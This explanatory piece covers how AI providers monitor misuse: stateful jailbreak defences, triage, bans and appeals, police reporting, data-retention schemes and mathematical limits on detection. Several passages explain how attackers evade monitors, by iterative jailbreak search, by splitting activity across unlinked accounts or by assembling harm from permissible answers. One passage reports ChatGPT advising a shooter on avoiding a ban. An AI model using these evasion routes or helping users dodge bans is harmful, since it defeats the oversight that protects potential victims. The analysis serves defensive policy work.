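In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the monitor and found a similar benefit. They tested it against two standard programs that search for a working jailbreak by making many similar attempts. The programs' success rates fell from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, although these tests included no benign traffic. Attackers who adapted to the defence still got past it in nearly every case.

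On real user prompts from public collections, the stateful version blocked 3.5% of benign traffic, compared with 0.35% for a monitor that judged each prompt separately. At 10 million benign requests a day, that would be 350,000 wrongly blocked requests instead of 35,000. One reason is that once the judge labelled a cluster harmful, the stateful version refused every later request that joined it, including those from unrelated people asking about the same subject. A provider could avoid many of these refusals by sending the cluster to an investigator instead, but more of the campaign's requests would go through during the review.

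## How flags become investigations, bans and reports

After a monitor flags an account, an investigator has to work out what the user was doing. For the account used to request the payroll email in forty employers' names, the investigator can check its other activity, who pays for it, and where the link in the email leads. A fake login page would point to fraud, while a page of advice on spotting phishing would suggest a training exercise.

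### Triage and review

Reviewers rarely have time to read every flag on the day it arrives, so the provider has to rank the flags. A simple method multiplies the probability of misuse by the harm it would do. If the harm of a spam campaign is set at 1 and that of a killing at 10,000, a flag with a 1% chance of revealing a planned killing scores 100, and a flag with a 45% chance of revealing spam scores 0.45. The ranking also has to account for urgency, because reviewers need to read a threat about tonight the same day but can often leave a slow fraud until tomorrow.

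The reviewer then reads the conversation in context. For dual-use requests, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange on its own, to avoid disrupting ordinary users.

The context of a blocked request led to one of the investigations that Anthropic described in September 2026. The request, which a classifier blocked in May, was for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed research would have made the virus more harmful. Such research can also help in developing vaccines, and the application presented the project as civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic therefore investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from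 countries where the company doesn't offer it.

### Linked accounts and attribution

Once a case looks serious, investigators search for the rest of the operation. Anthropic connected about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account because the sites shared a hosting setup. In one of OpenAI's phishing cases, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

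Some accounts linked to misuse may have been used only for legitimate work. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In its weapons cases, the company bans every account it can link to the people involved. This makes it harder for them to continue the weapons work, but it also ends their legitimate use of the service.

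Attribution, or establishing who is behind an operation, is often uncertain. Anthropic had only low confidence that a contractor, rather than a Chinese state agency itself, had used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. OpenAI banned Korean-speaking users whose activity overlapped with hacking that security researchers associate with North Korea, but said it couldn't make that attribution independently.

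A provider can ban an account without determining whether the user intended harm. In two cases involving research on toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries, which is easier to establish than intent. It withheld the researchers' names and said it was not claiming that they meant any harm.

### After the decision

Investigators may also need to warn victims, because banning an account doesn't reset stolen passwords or fix a security flaw in a victim's network. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the ShinyHunters criminals, who had used stolen keys, and then worked with victims, governments and other companies to deal with the damage. In another case, it gave Apple and Google details of a network of dating apps that passed off Claude's messages as those of real people.

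Information from one provider can start a case at another. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to its service after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. In 2025, OpenAI used one of Anthropic's published cases to connect an influence operation to people it had banned the year before.

Investigators also use what they learn to build new detectors. After one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, Anthropic expected more accounts to follow, so it built detectors for that person's habits. Such detectors work best against the same operator and may miss someone who does the same thing in a different way.

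### What 832 banned accounts did

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, but the analysis doesn't separate them by how they were found. The researchers chose accounts with enough evidence to classify, so the group is neither a complete list of such bans nor a random sample.

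They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. Most of the activity was preparation. About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to try to hide from security tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

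Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The scores are useful for triage because they show which signs of danger can mislead. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A reviewer who ranked accounts by the number of suspicious techniques would put some of the most dangerous ones in the middle of the queue. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the score after the researchers removed skill from the score. Accounts that used lateral movement averaged 56.4,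 compared with 46.8 for all accounts, although this may partly reflect how the researchers built the score.

The clearest example is the espionage campaign Anthropic made public in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Its operators had built software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and make decisions along the way. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic has since been developing detectors for this kind of automated, multi-step activity.

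### How cases come to light

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian espionage operation whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a known state hacking group. The operators used Claude to build tools, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also automated the work of changing their malware whenever a security product detected it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count is of organisations "targeted", including some that appeared only in the operators' plans or reconnaissance.

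Even so, the confirmed damage was serious. The operators took mail from at least eight organisations and copied a North African government database with more than 300,000 identity records. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first noticed them or how long they had been using Claude, but the operation lasted at least several days, because they spent that long on one stolen drone system.

Other published cases, including those in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), have similar gaps. The table lists what the two companies disclosed. Its November 2025 entry is based on Guru and colleagues' later analysis.

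| Case | First sign | Time running | Harm or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 espionage | Not given | Not given | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
| GTG-20006 | Not given | At least several days | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records |
| Hacktivist targeting European political parties | Not given | About a month | Internal access at 14 or more organisations |
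| Dating apps with AI personas | Not given | At least two weeks | At least 25,000 people in conversations with the personas |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project | Not given | Daily radio broadcasts |
| "No Bell", pro-Russian articles in Africa | Lead from Meta | Not given | Articles on African news sites; few social media followers |
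| "Date Bait", a romance scam run from Cambodia | Not given | Not given | Probably hundreds of victims a month |

Outside tips matter because each organisation sees a different part of an operation. A provider sees people drafting articles, a social network sees the accounts that post them, and outside researchers may find out who pays. Sometimes the provider sees the operation first. Anthropic banned the account of a surveillance company that was still piloting its product, and found no evidence that the company had used the product's later stages against real people.

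Without start dates, outsiders can't tell how quickly either company detects misuse. The harm figures are also uncertain, and many come from the criminals themselves. In the "Date Bait" case, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and couldn't verify their claims about victims and income. By October 2025 the company had reported on more than 40 networks, but it chose which cases to publish, and they may differ from the rest.

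### What a ban stops

A ban cuts off the model's help and forces the user to spend time and money on a replacement. This can end a small scam, but persistent operators often return. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access to Claude within days. OpenAI banned accounts working for "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, about a year after it first reported disrupting the group.

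A ban also does not undo what the user has already built. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped further engineering work with Claude, but the system, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, was already running on the agency's own equipment with a local AI model. Part of a Chinese influence network continued posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

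Other operators spread their work over several models from the start. The dating-app company used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. If only one provider had banned the company, it could have looked for a replacement for that provider's model and kept using the others. Anthropic therefore shared its findings with the other AI companies involved.

Banning an account can also stop investigators from seeing what an operation does next. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on a campaign that was clearly the same one. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model, and the company learned this only because the account was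 still open. OpenAI used details from the report to find matching posts, most of which had almost no audience, and eventually banned the account.

Investigators therefore have a reason to wait before banning someone, but the provider may be helping with the harm while they wait. Waiting is easier to justify when a user is editing reports about unpopular posts than when an attacker is emptying mailboxes. The provider can also restrict what the model will do for the account during the investigation, though a sudden change may alert the user.

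### Wrongful bans and appeals

Some bans will be mistakes unless the provider requires near certainty, which would leave many harmful accounts open. A mistaken ban can cost a developer their income or cut off a whole company because of one employee. The 832 accounts can't show how often bans are mistaken, because Guru and colleagues selected accounts with detailed evidence of malicious activity.

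An appeal can supply evidence that the provider didn't have. A security tester can show a contract with the company whose systems they were testing, a novelist can send the manuscript, and a business can show that someone stole its API key. The original reviewer may be reluctant to reverse their own decision, so a second person should examine the appeal. That person also needs the account's full record, since an innocent-looking conversation may be only one part of a harmful project.

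The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly banned users appeal, along with a tenth of the others, the provider will receive 120 appeals, 25 of them justified. If it grants 20 of the justified appeals and rejects the rest, it will have reversed 2% of its bans, although 5% were wrong. Of the 30 wrong bans still in place, 25 were never appealed. Those users may not have known how to appeal, or may have moved to another service.

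Providers also have a reason to explain bans vaguely, because a real offender could learn from a precise explanation what to change. But an honest user can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A provider can reduce the problem by naming the rule and the general type of activity while keeping the exact signals secret.

A provider can also ask questions before imposing a ban, as Microsoft usually does on Azure. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. Identity checks can help establish who or where someone is, but not what they intend. Honest people may also fail because they lack the right document or don't want to hand it over.

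### A threat to a sheriff's office

For most misuse, a ban is the strongest action a provider takes. But if a user seems likely to attack someone, closing the account does little to protect the victim, so the provider has to decide whether to tell the police.

Anthropic reported a 30-year-old Florida woman to the authorities in September 2026, after an automated system flagged her messages and human reviewers judged them serious. According to the arrest report, she told Claude early on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

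Deputies arrested the woman at her home. She faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the sheriff said she had described using Claude like a "diary". According to a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August.

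The reviewers had seen the woman identify a specific target and claim to have a weapon, which together are much stronger evidence than an angry remark. They still couldn't know whether she would act, and the arrest doesn't settle that question because nobody can observe what she would have done without it.

### The police report as a bet

The cost calculation used earlier for bans also works here, with one addition. A report helps only if the police can prevent the attack. Let C be the harm that a report does to someone who would never have attacked anyone, H the harm of an attack, and e the chance that a report prevents it. Reporting does more good than harm on average if the probability of an attack is above

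C / (C + e × H)

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a mistaken report. If police could prevent one attack in five, the provider should report any user whose chance of attacking is above about 0.05%. If they could prevent only one in twenty, the threshold would rise to 0.2%.

These thresholds are far below the 98% in the earlier example, where the provider could prevent much of the harm by banning the account. But if the provider reported 1,000 users who each had a 0.1% chance of attacking, police would on average visit 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some of those visits could end in a criminal charge, a lost job or violence, and C should include these harms. Disagreements about reporting may therefore be as much about what the police will do as about how dangerous the user is.

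### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in an attack connected with the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI had reportedly banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in 2025 without telling police. A Mother Jones investigation found that ChatGPT had also advised the attacker on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

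The province of British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. They allege that the company flagged the account in June 2025 and chose not to alert police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested the claims, and the case centres on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company.

The province and the school board make the strongest public case for earlier reporting. If the allegations are right, OpenAI had about eight months to pass on a warning. Police may also know things a provider doesn't, such as whether the user owns guns or has threatened people before. A conversation that gives the provider only a weak suspicion could be decisive when combined with those records. After a ban, the provider may see nothing more from the user, so the police may be the only people able to follow up.

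One argument against reporting users to the police is that some may be falsely accused. People write violent fiction, make jokes and vent anger they will never act on, and a transcript often isn't enough to distinguish them from someone with a plan. Reporting may also do the most damage to people who are already in distress. If users expect their words to reach the police, some will stop confiding in a chatbot, including people it might have persuaded to seek help. Dellinger asks what support someone who writes such messages may need. Wilkins sees a "genuine tension" between users' privacy and companies' responsibility to prevent violence.

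OpenAI contacts police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk, which reflects some of this caution. Requiring the risk to be imminent excludes many people who are only angry, but it can also exclude someone planning an attack that is months away.

The Tumbler Ridge decision may have been harder than it looks now that everyone knows which account belonged to a killer. A fair judgement would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and what their owners went on to do. If there were only ten, reporting them all would have been worth doing for a chance to prevent the shooting, but police could hardly have investigated 50,000.

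Altman has publicly apologised, but the plaintiffs suing OpenAI claim that it never delivered the safety reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). The federal government said the Mother Jones findings raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

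British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. In October, OpenAI asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

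## What data must be kept, and who may see it

An investigator can read an old conversation only if someone has kept it. Many business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want ZDR because they handle other people's secrets. Providers offer it only to approved business customers, so it doesn't cover someone using ChatGPT or Claude on a personal plan.

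Even zero data retention (ZDR) agreements have exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years despite such an agreement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which staff check because the law requires the company to report them.

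### What a monitor loses when the text is gone

A real-time monitor works under zero data retention (ZDR) because it can score a request while the model is answering, but it can't compare that request with one from last week. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but the two together may point to an attack.

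The least a provider can keep is one score per account, which is all that CUSUM, the running sum described earlier, requires. The provider could delete every prompt and still notice an account whose suspicious conversations add up. But if an account has asked for the payroll email eleven times, the scores may look the same whether a clerk rewrote one email or a fraudster wrote to the staff of eleven employers. To tell the two apart, the provider would need the text or something derived from it, such as an embedding.

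A score also depends on the detector that produced it. If a provider learns of a new kind of attack on the 20th of the month, it can run a new detector over stored text from the 1st. Old scores can't replace that text, because the old detector wasn't built to detect the attack.

Some providers keep part of the text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes two rules for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business offers other companies' models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for that long. The difference matters most when misuse is spread across many requests. If a harmful project takes 20 requests and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of flagging each, AWS would keep one request on average, and sometimes none, under the first rule, but all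 20 under the second.

Keeping conversations for thirty days would cover the three weeks during which criminals used one stolen Claude key, but not the nine weeks that a subtle campaign might take to detect by Khilar's calculation. The provider could keep a running score past the deletion date, but nobody could then reread the early conversations.

The main arrangements differ as follows:

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the keys | Who reviews flags | What monitoring can detect |
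|---|---|---|---|---|
| No storage (ordinary ZDR) | Nobody, apart from the exceptions | No stored text to unlock | Provider, where an exception applies | Misuse visible in one request |
| Scores only | Nobody | No stored text to unlock | Provider, without the text | Accounts whose scores add up |
| 30 days with the provider | Provider or cloud company | Provider, or the customer if it chooses | Approved staff of the provider or cloud company | Patterns across requests and accounts |
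| Customer storage | Customer | Customer | Customer; OpenAI also receives a category and severity | Patterns across the customer's own traffic |
| Encrypted storage for automated systems | Provider | Customer, in OpenAI's August design | Customer; OpenAI receives a category and severity | Patterns across the traffic kept |

The keys here are encryption keys, without which stored text is unreadable.

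### How the rules changed during 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said the company had de-emphasised offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". Four months later, the company made data storage a condition of using its strongest models.

The new rule took effect on 9 June with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, including for organisations that previously had zero data retention. By default no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

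Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions. On 12 June, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models, citing a US export-control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Customers who had already enabled data sharing for a whole AWS account were advised to restore the zero-retention setting. The models later became available again.

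In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero data retention would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer if competitors didn't follow. But it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests.

OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it previewed on 19 August. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, but OpenAI's staff cannot access the text. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a second version, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

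In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's own cloud account and send flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Customers can decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

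Both systems have since moved beyond previews. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS is in public beta on Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's Foundry to follow. OpenAI now lists both versions of PSP in its API data rules. The rules refer customers to an appendix of the technical white paper OpenAI had promised for September, so the paper has appeared.

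The 30-day rule still applies by default, and Anthropic extended it to Claude Fable 5.2 in November. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can also get temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their internal business applications until they move to EFS. AWS set 31 December 2026 as the end of this period on Bedrock. Until then, some customers can use the models without the storage that Anthropic called essential in August. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but without stored text, nobody can look for an attack spread over several weeks.

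### Why February and June were not a simple reversal

The February statement concerned chemical and biological weapons, where the main danger is that one good answer gives someone knowledge they lacked. Blocking the answer in real time is therefore much more useful than flagging it the next day, when the person already has the knowledge. A next-day flag may also point to a vaccine researcher whose work looks the same as an attacker's, which is probably part of why Anthropic found such flags hard to act on.

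In June, Anthropic pointed to state espionage, data extortion and repeated attempts to find a version of a prompt that gets past a filter. These kinds of misuse take many requests, so a provider that detects them partway through can still block later requests. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that discarded each request after scoring it could easily have missed how the requests were connected.

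The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Stored text can also protect the biological safeguards, because someone looking for a way past a filter may want help with a pathogen. EFS looks for attempts to develop biological as well as cyber capabilities. Anthropic's investigation of the chikungunya application began with a request that a classifier had blocked. By autumn, the company was treating offline evidence about biology as useful in at least some cases.

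### Running a detector that staff can't watch

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's software must still decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored, even when the provider promises that staff can't read it. Customer-held keys protect the stored copy, but not the decrypted copy in the computer's memory while the detector is working.

Confidential computing is designed to close that gap. It would work roughly like this:

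1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in encrypted form and puts the key in a key service, a program that decides which software may use it.
2. The provider starts its detector inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. *How Confidential Computing Works* explains that even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read the text there.
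3. The processor computes a hash of the detector's code and signs it with a secret built into the chip. The signed result, called an attestation, identifies the code that is running.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with the version the customer approved. If they match, it releases the key to the enclave.
5. The detector decrypts the stored conversations, compares them and decides whether to raise a flag.
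6. The enclave sends out only the flag and erases the decrypted text.

If someone changed the detector so that it copied the text elsewhere, its hash would change and the key service would not release the key. This protects the text better than a rule against employees reading it. Tetali, who leads a team building private infrastructure at OpenAI, makes this case for the company in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but describes the technology in general and doesn't tie it to PSP. Anthropic's announcement of EFS covers storage, keys, access policies and audit logs, but not enclaves.

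*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that run the network and the monitoring system itself. The monitoring system is the hardest to assess. An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. The provider has reason to keep the code secret, because people could use it to learn what the detector misses. An independent auditor could inspect the code and tell customers which hash to approve. But every software update changes the hash, and Tetali lists updates among the open problems. If the provider updates the detector weekly, someone has to inspect it weekly, or customers have to approve new versions without knowing what they do.

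Limiting what a flag can contain reduces how much information a bad detector could leak. If each flag has one of 16 categories and one of 4 severity levels, there are 64 possible combinations, so a flag carries at most 6 bits of information. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 24,000 bits, so the detector would need about 4,000 flags to leak it. A customer could prevent this by capping the number of flags, although a detector might also leak information through the timing of its flags.

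Unless the main model also runs in an enclave, the provider's servers first process the prompt in ordinary memory to answer it, and none of this protects the text during that step. Customers with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) already accept this risk.

### Confidentiality and court orders

Some customers can't let a provider's reviewer see their text, however careful the reviewer is. Anthropic's customers gave as examples privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. A company that adds a vendor to hold its data may also have to notify its clients and change its contracts.

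Storing the data with the customer resolves most of these concerns. The text stays where the customer already keeps sensitive records, and people already cleared to see it review the flags. Pogorelec reports that under EFS, neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. A customer whose duties forbid even automated analysis by an outsider would still have a problem, but it would have the same problem with any model it doesn't run itself.

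Stored text can also end up in court. In the New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, and the company has had to produce 20 million of them. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention (ZDR) were unaffected because it never had their data. The best argument for not storing text at all is that a court order can override a promise to delete it after 30 days.

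Customer storage only partly protects prompts and answers from demands in lawsuits. If OpenAI or Anthropic holds no copy, someone suing the provider can demand less from it. But the customer now holds a month of prompts and answers that it might otherwise have discarded, and someone suing the customer could ask for those. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the provider could obtain the customer's copy.

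When the text is encrypted on OpenAI's servers and the customer controls the keys, someone who obtains only the files should not be able to read it. OpenAI's rules exclude this text from human review "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that someone could still read the logs under a legal order, perhaps by getting the key from the customer.

### When the customer is the suspect

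Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief is using an insurance company's key, the insurer wants to know, and it can quickly check whether one of its own teams ran the network scans. It also wants to know if an employee misuses the model, or if an AI agent breaks into an internal database without instructions. The insurer's security staff can interview people and examine computers, which the provider can't.

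Sending flags only to the customer works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. One dating-app company passed off Claude's messages as coming from real people. If only that company had received the flags about its account, it would have had no reason to act on them, and they might have shown it which activity to disguise.

OpenAI's design handles this better because the company receives its own signal and can use it to decide on enforcement. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia describes an arrangement in which the provider holds the alert but the customer holds the case. Anthropic's main protection is to limit EFS to eligible organisations. It designed EFS with large banks and other established companies, which are unlikely to be fronts for a criminal group. But eligibility checks provide little information about a company whose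 business later changes, or about the customers of a product built on Claude.

Separate storage may also hide links between customers. Suppose a thief steals API keys from ten companies and uses each for a few requests a day. A provider that holds all the text can compare the ten accounts and find the same unusual instructions in each. A detector that may examine only one customer's data at a time would find just a small change in each account. It could export an embedding of each suspicious request for comparison, but that would reveal more information than exporting only a category and a severity.

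Cloud companies divide the data further. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards and the data never leaves its systems. A thief who used one key on each cloud would leave evidence with two companies, and neither would have all of it.

### Flags the provider can't check

Besides clearing individual users, human reviewers can read a sample of flags so the provider learns what share are correct and why the others are wrong. Without the text, it has to rely on the customers' answers.

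Customers' answers about whether flags were correct will be biased. Suppose the system raises 200 flags, of which 20 are correct. In 15 of these, a thief or a dishonest employee was responsible, and the customer confirms the misuse. In the other five, the customer was responsible and reports a false alarm. The provider would calculate a precision of 7.5% when it is really 10%. The error is small, but in all five missing cases the customer is still misusing the model.

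Monitoring can also flag innocent customers. If OpenAI suspended one based only on the flag's category and severity, it would be acting on evidence that nobody at the company had read. OpenAI says the customer can investigate using its own records and share relevant text if it wants to appeal. This helps a business whose security test looked like an attack, but it helps a law firm much less if the text that would clear it is privileged. OpenAI could not tell from the firm's silence whether it had misused the model.

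Under a policy called Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR on particular models from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag. OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before withdrawing ZDR, so a guilty customer has time to stop or move elsewhere. OpenAI may also be unable to review earlier text, because it can keep flagged content only once the policy applies to that customer.

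Gogia considers the general approach feasible because security teams have long worked from signals derived from data they don't keep. Verification, in Gogia's view, is the hard part. For now, customers mostly have to rely on the providers' own descriptions. Neither company had published an independent audit when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared. An auditor could run the detectors on test traffic containing known attacks and harmless lookalikes, which would give customers error rates without anyone reading their text. This test would not show how often the detectors are right about real customers, because that also depends on how much misuse there is.

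## What evasion and dual use put out of reach

An audit can measure how often a monitor is wrong, and a better monitor may make fewer errors, but neither can supply evidence that is missing from the provider's data. If harmful and legitimate use look almost the same in those data, any monitor must either miss most of the misuse or flag a great many legitimate users.

### A ceiling on recall

Total variation distance measures how different two kinds of usage look. Let p₁(x) be the probability that a harmful conversation looks like x in the provider's records, and p₀(x) the probability that a legitimate one does. The distance is half the sum of the differences over every possible x:

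distance = ½ × Σ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|

It is 0 if the two kinds of conversation look exactly alike and 1 if they have nothing in common. It is also the largest possible gap, for any group of conversations, between the share of misuse that falls in the group and the share of legitimate use that does. The conversations a monitor flags are one such group. For that group the two shares are the monitor's recall and its false positive rate, so

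recall − false positive rate ≤ distance

At a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall is at most 5.1%. The hypothetical provider, with 100 harmful conversations a day, would flag about five of them at best, along with 10,000 legitimate ones.

A monitor can reach that ceiling only if the evidence is concentrated in a few conversations. Suppose 5% of fraudsters paste in the address of their fake login page, and the rest write exactly what payroll clerks write. The provider can flag every conversation containing such an address and almost no honest ones. If the only difference is instead a phrase that appears in 15% of harmful conversations and 10% of legitimate ones, recall is much lower. The distance is 0.05 in both cases, but to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, the provider can flag only one in a hundred conversations containing the phrase, which gives a recall of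 0.15%.

The distance depends on what the provider records. It is 0 for the text of the clerk's and the fraudster's emails, but adding account data can increase it. Deleting data can only reduce it. Users who expect monitoring can also reduce it by behaving more like ordinary customers.

### What linked conversations add

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how the ceiling rises when a provider can link several conversations to one person. For n independent conversations,

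distance ≤ √(nD / 2)

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per conversation under misuse, the same quantity that determined CUSUM's delay. For the phrase in the example, D is about 0.012. The ceiling grows with the square root of n, so it takes four times as many linked conversations to double it.

| Linked conversations | Pinsker's ceiling on the distance | Best possible recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
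|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.15% |
| 25 | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 78% | 7% |
| 400 | No limit | About 50% |
| 1,000 | No limit | 96% |

The last column shows the recall of the likelihood-ratio test, which here counts how often the phrase appears. Pinsker's inequality sets no limit beyond about 164 conversations, but even at 400 the best test still misses about half of the misuse.

These gains disappear if the provider doesn't know which conversations belong together. When one person holds 400 conversations through 400 unconnected accounts, the first row of the table applies to each account. On average, the provider would flag 0.6 accounts out of those 400, compared with 0.4 out of 400 honest ones. Counting the phrase across all traffic doesn't help. In 5 million ordinary conversations it would appear about 500,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 670, and the 400 harmful conversations would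 add only 20.

### Harm assembled from permissible answers

A person can keep each conversation close to legitimate use by never asking for anything harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a knowledgeable user can assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each permissible. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't prevent this, because the parts may come from separate conversations and honest users may need each one.

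The argument works only if the user knows which parts to ask for and how to combine them, and sometimes the user doesn't. For example, a model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter of any forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that people have to assess the practical risk case by case. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring.

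The same paper applies Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, so no filter can correctly sort all code into harmful and harmless. This rules out only a perfect filter, and imperfect ones such as antivirus software are still useful. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

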